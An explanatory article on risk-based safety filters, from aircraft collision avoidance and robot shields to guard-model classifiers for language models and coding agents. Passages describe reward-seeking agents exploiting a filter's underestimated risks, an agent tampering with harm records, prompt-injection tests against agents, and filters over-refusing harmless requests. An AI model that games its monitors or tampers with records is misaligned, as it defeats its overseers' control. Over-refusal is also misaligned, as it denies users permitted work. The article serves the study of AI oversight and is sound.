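ACAS Xa did not outperform TCAS on every measure. It gave an advisory in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. The encounters where ACAS Xa gave no advisory involved aircraft converging very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no loss of safety from them. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS was slightly more effective when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xa also failed to give pilots a traffic alert at least five seconds before the instruction to manoeuvre in 104 encounters, compared with 71 for TCAS.

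Real flights revealed problems that had not appeared in the models. During development, test crews flew 279 scripted encounters, and the team updated its simulations based on the results. A nine-month trial across the United States then led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking of other aircraft. Katz and colleagues also describe attempts to replace the table with deep reinforcement learning, but the resulting controllers were often brittle. Compressing the table into a neural network worked better, and the network became an early test case for methods that prove properties of such networks.

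A TCAS advisory protects an aircraft only if the pilot follows it. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 after the pilots of one obeyed an air traffic controller whose instruction contradicted TCAS. Pilots now have to give TCAS priority over the controller.

European Union (2025) rules allow large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry ACAS Xa instead of TCAS. Most helicopters have neither. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., although TCAS had worked as designed. It was the first mid-air collision involving an airliner worldwide in nine years. In 2026, the NTSB, the US accident investigator, recommended that all helicopters in the airspace around the busiest US airports carry ACAS Xr, a version for rotorcraft, once its standard is published.

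## Errors in the estimated risk

In practice, a filter relies on estimates of risk, which can be wrong. A common argument for relative margins is that they need less accurate estimates, because a filter that only compares actions with each other can misjudge the overall level of danger and still tell which actions are much worse than others. This argument holds only for some kinds of error.

### Errors that all actions share

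Suppose the delivery robot's sensors miss most vehicles, so the filter underestimates every risk threefold. Waiting has a true risk of 0.05 and going slowly 0.12, but the filter rates them at about 0.017 and 0.04. With a ceiling of c = 0.05, going slowly should fail, yet it passes. A risk-ratio margin of r = 2 blocks it either way, because 0.12 is more than twice 0.05 and 0.04 is more than twice 0.017. If the filter multiplies every risk by the same positive factor k, the test becomes

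k × risk(a) ≤ r × k × m

and k cancels.

An additive margin is immune to a different error. If the filter adds the same amount b to every risk, the test becomes

risk(a) + b ≤ m + b + ε

and b cancels. Suppose the filter overlooks a danger that adds 0.08 to the risk of every action, so it rates true risks of 0.10 and 0.12 at 0.02 and 0.04. With ε = 0.05, both actions pass, as they would with correct estimates. A ceiling of 0.05 passes both as well, although it should block both.

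The safety-ratio margin tolerates a third kind of error, the omission of a danger that the robot's actions don't affect. If a falling branch is equally likely to hit the robot whatever it does, independently of the traffic, that danger multiplies every action's chance of staying safe by the same number. The ratios between those chances don't change, so a filter that leaves out branches still gives the right safety-ratio verdicts.

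An additive margin is immune only to errors that add the same amount to every risk, and a risk ratio only to errors that multiply every risk by the same factor. The threefold underestimate that caused the ceiling to fail also causes an additive margin of 0.05 to wrongly allow going slowly, because it shrinks the gap in risk between waiting and going slowly from 0.07 to 0.023. Adding 0.02 to every risk can cause a similar failure with a maximum risk ratio of 2. If the true risks are 0.01 and 0.03, the filter should reject the second action, but it allows the action when it estimates the risks at 0.03 and 0.05.

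Even an error that multiplies every risk by the same factor can change which actions a relative threshold permits, if it pushes estimates up to 1. In the reversing truck example, the true risks of the three actions are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and a ratio of 1.2 permits only waiting. If the filter triples every risk and caps the result at 1, all three estimates become 1, so it permits all three actions.

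### Errors that differ between actions

Suppose instead that each estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, independently of the others. A ceiling of 0.05 depends on only one estimate, so it might allow an action with a true risk of 0.10. A ratio limit of 2 depends on two estimates whose errors can compound, so it might allow an action eight times as risky as the safest one. For example, if waiting has a true risk of 0.01 and an estimate of 0.02, and going slowly has a true risk of 0.08 and an estimate of 0.04, the ratio limit allows going slowly.

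The filter uses the lowest of several risk estimates as its reference, and the lowest estimate is often one that happens to be too low. Suppose every action has a true risk of 0.10, and the estimation errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest estimate then averages 0.089 with two actions, 0.069 with ten and 0.050 with a hundred. With r = 2 and a hundred actions, the limit is twice the reference, or about 0.10, so the filter blocks roughly half of the actions even though all are equally risky. An absolute ceiling of 0.12 would block about 16% of them on average, regardless of the number of actions.

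A reference that is too low makes the filter too strict, but treating the wrong action as the safest is more dangerous. Suppose the filter correctly rates the risk of waiting at 0.05. Nine movements each have a true risk of 0.10, which the filter rates at either 0.04 or 0.16 with equal probability. In 511 cases out of 512, it rates at least one of them at 0.04 and so mistakes a movement for the safest action. If the filter falls back on the action it rates safest, it then doubles the robot's risk. The earlier bounds on total risk depend on the assumption that this fallback adds no avoidable risk, but here it adds 0.05 each time.

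Sparse data can also reintroduce the risk ratio's failure at zero risk. If waiting has a true collision risk of 0.01 and the robot has waited 100 times, there is a 37% chance that it has recorded no collisions while waiting. A filter that uses the recorded frequency will then estimate the risk of waiting as zero and block every action with even one recorded collision.

A relative margin whose type matches the error is preferable when the error is in something that affects all actions, such as the amount of traffic, while a ceiling is better when the errors come from separate measurements of each action.

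### How a search for reward finds underestimated risks

Neither rule protects against an agent that searches for the filter's mistakes, even if it does so only by seeking reward. Suppose the agent can choose among 900 actions with a risk of 0.02 and 100 that earn more reward but have a risk of 0.30. The filter estimates every risk correctly except that of one dangerous action, which it rates at 0.02.

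A ceiling of 0.05 and a ratio of 2 both pass the same 901 actions, one of which is dangerous. An agent that picks among them at random has a 1 in 901 chance of picking the dangerous one. But that action also has the highest reward, so an agent that maximizes reward picks it every time and faces a true risk of 0.30.

An ordinary calibration test would not reveal the problem, because the 901 actions rated at 0.02 have an average risk of 0.0203, which makes the filter look almost perfectly calibrated. The test has to use the actions that the agent prefers, because those are the ones it will take. The danger also grows as the agent searches more thoroughly. If each dangerous action has an independent 1% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one passes is 10% when the search finds ten of them and 63% when it finds a hundred.

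*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes this effect in agents that learn to earn reward while keeping a cost, such as the number of accidents, below a limit. An agent that underestimates the cost of a dangerous state treats the state as safe and enters it in pursuit of high reward. The agent then often breaks the limit during training, even if a safe and successful policy exists.

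### The most cautious plausible theory

One remedy is to replace the best estimate of risk with a cautious one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a filter that uses several theories of how the world works, one of which is true, though which one is unknown. Averaging the theories' predictions could hide a danger that the true theory predicts. Acting on the most alarming prediction would be safe, but it would give far-fetched theories as much influence as well-supported ones.

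Their filter therefore accounts for each theory's plausibility, which is its probability given the data. When the data are independent observations from one unchanging source, the filter multiplies each theory's plausibility by the probability of harm under that theory and selects the theory with the highest product. With enough data, the risk under the selected theory is at least the true risk. This is because the true theory eventually becomes the most plausible one, and from then on another theory can match or exceed its product only if harm is at least as likely under that other theory.

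The result doesn't specify how much data is enough, and a learning agent's data rarely meet the condition, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. For the general case, Bengio and colleagues use a set of theories. They rank the theories by plausibility and keep a theory if

its plausibility ≥ α × the combined plausibility of it and every theory ranked above it

where α, between 0 and 1, is the plausibility parameter. The filter passes an action only if its risk is at most c under every theory in the set. A smaller α keeps more theories and makes the filter stricter.

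If an action has a risk of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.60 under three theories with plausibilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 respectively, its average risk weighted by plausibility is 0.047, so it passes a ceiling of 0.05. With α = 0.1, the filter keeps the first two theories and the action passes with a risk of 0.04. With α = 0.01, the filter also keeps the third theory and blocks the action. The rule for independent data also selects the third theory, because its product of plausibility and risk, 0.05 × 0.60, is the highest of the three.

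The guarantee for the set is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk in it is never below the true risk at any step, if

α < δ × the true theory's plausibility before any data

The proof uses Ville's inequality, which also underlies the bound for control barrier functions. Misleading data can make the true theory look less plausible for a while, but the chance that its plausibility ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. With a small enough α, the true theory therefore stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ.

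These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The true theory must be on the filter's list and start with a plausibility above zero, and the filter must be able to calculate the plausibilities. If the list is long enough to describe a real yard, the true theory might start with a tiny plausibility, and α would then have to be tiny too.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a bandit with ten options, or arms. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and the actual reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1. If the reward exceeds a threshold, set at about the average reward of a typical best arm, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Episodes last at most 25 steps.

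The agent favours arms that it expects to give high rewards, which are also the most likely to explode. The task is meant to represent situations in which something a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, and each is a theory. The agent considers them equally likely at first and updates their plausibilities after every reward.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four filters, which they call guardrails, at several ceilings. If a filter rejected every arm, the episode ended.

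| Risk compared with the ceiling | Result |
|---|---|
| Risk under the true theory | Almost no explosions at low ceilings, many at 0.1 |
| Average over all theories | No explosions at low ceilings, frequent ones at higher ceilings |
| Highest risk in the plausible set | From frequent explosions to almost no permitted actions, depending on α |
| Risk under the theory with the highest product | Few permitted actions, as with a low α |

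The filter that used the true theory was a benchmark, since no real filter has that information. Its failures at a ceiling of 0.1 came from risk accumulating over many actions, not from errors in the estimates. If 25 actions each have a risk of 0.1, their total risk is 0.93. The filter that used the average generally earned less reward than this benchmark.

With α close to 1, the plausible set contained little more than the leading theory, so the filter rarely rejected an arm and explosions were frequent. Taking more risk increased the reward up to a point, but at a ceiling of 0.1 the explosions came so early that the agent lost the chance to earn more. With α close to 0, the filter rejected almost every arm, even at the higher ceilings, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values of α, the filter performed much like the one that used the average, sometimes better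 and sometimes worse.

The guarantee holds only for small values of α, which make the filter strict. Each theory starts with a plausibility of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an α below 0.05 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.00005. If α is above roughly 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing in this task.

A further test measured how often the highest risk in the set exceeded the true risk when the agent chose arms at random. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for arms with a true risk of 0.5, a filter with a large α usually underestimated the risk. The high overall rate came from less dangerous arms. An agent that seeks reward would be drawn to the dangerous arms, where the estimates were worst.

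Bengio and colleagues list several open problems. A simple theory that fits all the data may still treat harmless actions as harmful, and they have not established a limit on how much this could hamper an agent. A practical filter would also have to approximate the plausibilities with a neural network, and an agent might learn to exploit loopholes in it.

An agent could also tamper with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, the data fit both the theory that harm is what actually happens and the theory that harm is whatever gets recorded. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to stay in the set. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the filter can then block the first attempt to tamper.

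### Cautious estimates and relative margins

A ceiling works well with a cautious estimate, because an action whose highest plausible risk is below c is safe enough under every plausible theory. A relative margin can fail even when the filter uses cautious estimates. Suppose going slowly has a risk between 0.05 and 0.3, and waiting has a risk between 0.01 and 0.2. If the filter compares the highest values, going slowly passes at r = 2, because 0.3 is less than twice 0.2. But the true risks might be 0.3 and 0.01, which would make going slowly 30 times as risky as waiting. Comparing the highest risk of going slowly with the lowest risk of waiting would rule this out, but a filter that did this would block almost everything.

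The filter could instead apply the margin within each theory. Suppose the risks of waiting and going slowly are 0.01 and 0.015 if traffic is light, and 0.2 and 0.3 if it is heavy. A ceiling of 0.05 blocks both actions unless the filter can rule out heavy traffic. A maximum ratio of 2 allows both actions under either theory, so the filter doesn't need to know how heavy the traffic is. This kind of case gives the strongest support to the claim that relative rules need less accurate estimates.

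However, the filter may then reject every action. For example, if a vehicle is coming from either the left or the right, moving left may be safest under one theory and moving right under the other. Each action fails under one of the theories, so the robot needs a fallback, such as choosing the action whose highest plausible risk is lowest.

### Later work on the guardrail

Bengio and other researchers have since developed the idea as part of Scientist AI, a system meant to predict events without goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it to filter another AI's actions. The filter would reject an action if the probability of harm crossed a set threshold, and it could point to the safest option if an action might be harmful under some interpretations of a safety policy.

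A more formal version, from the Montreal research organisation LawZero and its collaborators, uses a relative rule. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the filter compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it. It withholds the answer if giving it would multiply the odds of harm, p/(1 − p) for a probability p, by a set factor or more. The paper expresses this as a set increase in the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds.

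Suppose that factor is 2. If withholding carries a risk of 0.01, the limit for answering is just under 0.02, about the same as with a risk ratio of 2. At high risks, the rule is stricter than the risk ratio. For the robot in front of the truck, with waiting as the reference, the limit would be 0.57 instead of 0.8, so the robot could go slowly but not fast. Errors that multiply all the odds by the same factor don't change which actions the rule allows. A moderation classifier can make such an error if harmful messages were more common in its training data than in use.

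The researchers replace probabilities very close to 0 or 1 with a fixed minimum or maximum to avoid infinite log-odds. This also keeps the allowed risk from falling to zero when withholding is perfectly safe. With a minimum of 0.001, the filter can allow a risk of almost 0.002 in that case.

The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. The researchers note that cases where silence is itself risky need a different analysis, and that a filter for actions needs a cautious default action. They also set a separate limit on the added risk of a whole run, since many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable effect. Their proof assumes that the filter with ideal predictions would stay within this limit.

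Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a predictor that would cause harm despite the filter. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among equally accurate ones before training, multiplied by the factor by which training might increase that share. The researchers argue that both numbers are low, because a predictor could get past the filter only if its errors consistently hid the same harm in its answers to many different questions, and because the training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. But neither number can be calculated in practice, and the theorem doesn't cover ordinary mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. An agent whose actions are filtered could still find those mistakes while searching for reward.

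### Ranges learned from fixed data

A filter can protect itself against such a search if it has upper limits on risk that hold for all actions at once. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* calculates such limits from a fixed set of records, without letting the agent experiment. For each action in each state, the method counts how often each outcome occurred and puts a range around its estimated probability. The range extends in each direction by

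√(ln(2/δ′) ÷ 2N)

where N is the number of times the action appears in the records for that state. δ′ is the accepted chance that this one range misses the true probability. To get it, the researchers divide the accepted chance of any error in the whole model, 0.1 in their experiments, by the number of possible transitions.

With 1,000 possible transitions, δ′ is 0.0001. The range then extends 0.22 in each direction after 100 trials, 0.07 after 1,000 and 0.02 after 10,000. If an action leads directly to an accident in 1% of its recorded trials, the filter has to treat its risk as 0.23 after 100 trials, and can allow the action under a ceiling of 0.05 only after about 3,100 trials.

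With probability at least 0.9, every action the filter passes has a true look-ahead risk within the ceiling. Because this guarantee covers all actions together, an agent searching for reward can't find one whose risk was underestimated unless the records happened to be misleading. The guarantee requires that the designer knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and that every state has an action whose risk is below the ceiling.

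The researchers tested the filter on four tasks with ceilings of 0.2 or 0.01, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. They measured reward, which included penalties for unsafe states. With little data, the filtered agents did better on average than the unfiltered ones. In the largest task, a version of Pac-Man, even the worst 1% of filtered results beat the unfiltered average for every amount of data.

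The loss of availability was clearest in a frozen-lake task, where an agent had to reach a goal without falling into a hole. With small datasets, the filtered agents avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With large datasets, they did at least as well as the unfiltered agents.

The amount of data also changes how many actions pass a given ceiling. The researchers chose ceilings that worked well with small datasets, in which wide ranges made most risks look high. As more data narrowed the ranges, more actions passed, and in some tasks the filtered version of the policy that had produced the data began to earn less. A designer who keeps collecting data may therefore have to lower the ceiling.

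### Uncertain perception

So far, we have assumed that the agent's state is known. But a robot that relies on a camera may misjudge its position and look up the risks for the wrong place. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) address this in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* with conformal prediction, which turns a single guess into a set of possibilities.

The designer runs the perception network on labelled images not used in training, and chooses a cutoff so that the network gives the true state at least that much probability in about 95% of the images. For a new image, the filter uses the set of all states whose probability reaches the cutoff. This set includes the true state with a probability of at least 95%, provided that the new image comes from the same source as the labelled ones. The filter allows an action only if its risk is below the ceiling in every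 state in the set.

Scarbro and colleagues use a ceiling because a relative rule gives no guarantee over a whole run. For perfect perception, they prove that a ceiling of c keeps the total risk over T steps to at most 1 − (1 − c)ᵀ, if the agent never runs out of permitted actions. With c = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound is 0.96, so the guarantee is weak unless the ceiling is low. They have no such proof for uncertain perception.

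The researchers also don't yet have a guarantee for each action, because the filter changes which states the agent visits. Suppose the sets contain the true state 99% of the time near the middle of a taxiway and 59% of the time near its edge. If 90% of the labelled images come from the middle, the sets contain the true state 95% of the time overall. But if the aircraft spends half its time near the edge, that falls to 79%. They suggest collecting new images with the filter running and repeating the calibration, but leave this for later work.

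*Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* offers a partial answer.

That 2026 paper treats each complete run as one data point, so the error in the estimated position stays within a fixed distance at every measured moment of a run, with a chosen probability. The guarantee still holds only on average over runs like those used for calibration, and it doesn't cover any particular state. Calibration also requires knowing the true positions, and using fewer runs usually makes the distance larger and more restrictive.

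In a simulated taxiing task, Scarbro and colleagues found that larger sets of possible states led to fewer failures but more often left the aircraft stuck with no permitted action. When the sets were meant to contain the true state 95% of the time, the aircraft rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with an ordinary filter that used the network's best guess. At 99% and above, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary filter.

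*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) measures the network's error rate separately for each state. These rates don't depend on how often the agent visits a state, so they stay valid when its behaviour changes. The filter puts a range around each rate and uses the history of observations to work out every probability distribution over the agent's position that these ranges allow. An action passes only if its probability of being acceptable is at least β under every one of these distributions.

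The ranges are all correct with a chosen level of confidence. If they are, the agent stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least (β × γ)ᴴ, where γ is the lowest probability that an acceptable action keeps the agent safe for one step. With γ = 1, as in the experiments, and β = 0.95, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 36%. The method also requires an exact model of how actions change the state, and fog or a dirty lens could push the error rates outside their ranges.

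The researchers ran each filter 200 times per setting. These results are from the setting where each filter had the fewest failures. The single-estimate filter follows the same history but ignores the uncertainty in the error rates. The two pairs of taxiing results use different perception data, so the pairs are not comparable with each other.

| Task | Filter | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
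| Taxiing, first dataset | Conformal sets | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Taxiing, first dataset | Ranges | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Taxiing, second dataset | Single estimate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiing, second dataset | Ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Avoiding obstacles | Single estimate | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Avoiding obstacles | Ranges | 6% | 80% | 14% |

The conformal filter had the fewest failures on its dataset mainly because it stopped almost every run. At its most productive setting, it completed 25% of runs, and nearly all the others failed. The single-estimate filter completed 38% of runs on the same data.

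Caution reduced the share of completed runs more when the observations gave less information about the state. In a task where the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, each observation almost identified the state, and the agent completed at least 97% of runs without getting stuck under every filter. In the obstacle task, the agent had to tell 50 states apart using only three different observations. Scarbro and Mangal's ranges prevented most of the remaining failures in that task, but they also more than halved the share of runs that the agent completed.

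## Filtering what language models say and do

A chatbot can nearly always decline to answer, so its options are seldom all dangerous. Developers therefore mostly filter its output with a fixed cut-off and block whatever scores above it. Their main difficulty is that harmful requests are rare and resemble many harmless ones.

### From text to a score

A moderation classifier, often called a guard model, is usually a language model trained on examples labelled safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) distinguishes prompt classification, in which the guard model receives only the user's message, from response classification, in which it also receives the answer.

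The guard model outputs a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" rather than a probability. But like any language model, it assigns a probability to each word it might output next, and developers can turn these into a score. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.06 and "safe" 0.14, the score is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.14) = 0.3. A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would let this text through.

A filter can also score an answer while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that do this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They score each new batch of text together with the user's prompt, because some harmful answers look harmless on their own.

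Cunningham and colleagues also use a linear probe, a kind of classifier that needs much less computation. While a language model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers, and the probe turns a weighted sum of these into a probability of harm. They estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the probe's output over several tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop a harmless answer.

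For a tool call, the classifier receives the agent's proposed command and some of the conversation that led to it. Blocking the command prevents its effects, whereas blocking an answer only withholds information from someone who might misuse it.

### Probability and severity

A guard model's score of 0.3 usually means a 30% chance that the text counts as harmful under some policy. It does not measure how bad the harm would be or how likely anyone is to get hurt. An obvious insult can get a score near 1, for example, even though it may do little damage.

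Google's *Safety settings*, the documentation for its Gemini models, distinguishes the probability that content is unsafe from its severity. The system rates only the probability, as negligible, low, medium or high, and developers choose the rating at which blocking starts. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many readers would consider the second sentence more severe.

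Google's cloud service gives each category of harm separate scores for probability and severity, according to *Safety and content filters*. But *SafetySetting*, a reference page for an older version of the service, states that blocking uses the probability score unless the developer selects another method.

Suppose one message has a 60% chance of being mild harassment and another has a 5% chance of containing usable instructions for a poison. A cut-off of 0.5 blocks the first and allows the second, when it should probably do the reverse. Google's settings let developers choose a separate cut-off for each category, which helps with this pair but not with the two robot sentences, because they belong to the same category.

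### Rare harm and repeated checks

If 0.1% of a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and falsely blocks 0.5% of harmless ones stops 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 16% of its blocks are correct. Cutting the false-block rate to 0.05% without missing more harmful requests would make about two thirds of the blocks correct.

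A classifier's scores can overstate risk when harmful requests are rarer in use than in its training data. Developers often train classifiers on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Suppose that in such data, nine in ten examples with a score of 0.9 are harmful. If only one request in a thousand is harmful in use, the same score corresponds to odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. A developer who read the score as a 90% risk would overestimate the risk by a factor of about 100.

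An agent's chance of being falsely blocked during a task grows with the number of tool calls it makes. If the false-block rate is 0.5% and errors are independent, an agent that makes 200 harmless tool calls is blocked at least once with probability 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.63. A rate that would go unnoticed in a short chat can therefore interrupt most long tasks. A block that requires one retry is far less disruptive than one that ends the task.

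### How well calibrated the scores are

The usual measure of calibration for guard models is the expected calibration error. Researchers group a model's verdicts by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 800 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 90% right, and 200 with 70% confidence and gets 60% right. The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 6 points.

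Accurate classifiers are not always well calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared several guard models and found the lowest average calibration error, 8.75 percentage points, in its own model, LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at separating harmful from harmless text, but their confidence was less reliable. The paper also counted wrong verdicts made with over 90% confidence, since a small change to the cut-off will not correct them. Qwen3Guard made considerably more of these errors than LLaDA-Guard.

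A guard model that reasons before giving its verdict can leave the developer with almost no choice of cut-off. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested guard models that handle both text and images. One that gave only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling (dividing its raw scores by a single constant) reduced to 1.5%. In a model that wrote out its reasoning first, 99.8% of the scores were at 0 or 1. When only 1% of harmless content was allowed to be blocked, that model kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

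*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models gave different scores to paraphrases of the same answer, and that smaller models were less consistent than larger ones. Training the models to score paraphrases alike also improved their calibration.

A filter can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that gives every request a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer can still use badly calibrated scores if they rank requests in the right order, by setting the cut-off to block a chosen number of requests. Temperature scaling doesn't change which requests are blocked this way, because it leaves their order unchanged.

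### Classifiers for dangerous knowledge

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on filters in public use. It built its strictest filters for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. SC Media reports that a probe on the model's internal activations first screens all traffic, and a classifier then makes the final decision on whatever the probe flags.

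If the classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers it instead. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Wrongly blocking a harmless request does less harm when the user still gets an answer, which justifies blocking at a lower probability of harm. Suppose missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Blocking is then worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds about 0.001. If an answer from the weaker model is only a tenth as bad as a refusal, blocking becomes worthwhile at about 0.0001.

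Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin", meaning that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin makes a fixed cut-off stricter, so it is absolute rather than relative. Anthropic made it larger than for any earlier model. In late June, the company added a classifier that blocked a newly reported way around the safeguards in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

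The false blocks were concentrated in certain subjects, so an average over all sessions doesn't show how often a biologist or a security engineer is blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model, although Fable 5 later answered it normally. In an outside test covered by *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

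Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that it could release the model sooner for other uses, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August, it rewrote the rules that define harmful biology requests, retrained the classifier and reduced biology-related switches by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests but gave no miss rate, so the 85% measures only the gain in availability. After a further update in September, some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

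The cut-off is fixed, but what counts as harmful is partly relative. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes: prohibited uses, high-risk uses that serve both attackers and defenders, low-risk uses that serve both, and benign uses. The classifiers should block the first two classes and allow the last. They also block much of the low-risk class as a safety margin. Finding a software flaw is low-risk if other widely available models could easily find it, and high-risk otherwise. The same answer can therefore become acceptable when a competitor releases a better model, because withholding it no longer prevents much harm.

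#### Cost and refusals

In January 2026, before Fable 5, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs for a filter to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They generally set the cut-off so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then paid people to try to get past each filter, and counted it as a serious failure if one approach produced detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

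| Design | Computing cost | Serious failures found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

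The large savings in compute come from using two stages. In the final design, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier, and the filter combines their scores with nearly equal weights. The probe can flag many harmless requests because a flag only triggers a second check. The probe adds almost no compute, whereas the small classifier that did the same job in the third design accounted for about 77% of that design's compute.

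The final design clearly used less compute, but testers found too few failures to show with confidence that it was also the safest. At the first design's failure rate, they would have found about 3.7 serious failures on average in 198,000 attempts. Even if attempts were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the final design's refusal rate in a shadow deployment, in which the filter scored a month of real traffic without affecting the answers. They contrast the resulting rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system. However, their own version of that earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is much smaller. Two of the other designs also had lower refusal rates than the final one.

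The 0.38% figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced these filters. They are named after a constitution, a written list of rules from which the researchers generated training examples. On 5,000 conversations from the Claude website, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic later described both increases as drawbacks that the newer system was meant to reduce.

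Researchers also measure false blocks with over-refusal benchmarks, which contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. These benchmarks show which kinds of harmless requests a filter wrongly blocks, but not how often users will be blocked, because such prompts are far more common in the benchmarks than in ordinary use.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

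Coding agents run commands on a user's computer, and many ask for permission first, but people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In August 2026, the company began replacing these requests with a classifier by default on most of its subscription plans.

To compare human review with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, in each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's block rate stayed the same. The experiment measured only how often each missed dangerous commands, so it doesn't show which blocked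 harmless commands more often.

Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to work in, so differences in their tasks may explain part of the gap.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the classifier with artificial examples of dangerous actions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the computer system it was protecting. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hostile text in web pages and other material could lead an agent to take harmful actions. With the classifier on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against each of three Claude models. Without it, an average of only 0.09% succeeded, so the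 models themselves accounted for nearly all of the resistance. OpenAI's own automatic reviewer reduced successful attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%.

#### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version. Actions that only read files run unchecked, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't influence the verdict.

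Like the filters for dangerous knowledge, the classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check with an instruction to block when in doubt. If this check flags an action, the classifier processes the same information again, this time reasoning step by step.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real ones) | 6.6% | 17% |
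| Dangerous actions missed (1,000 artificial ones) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

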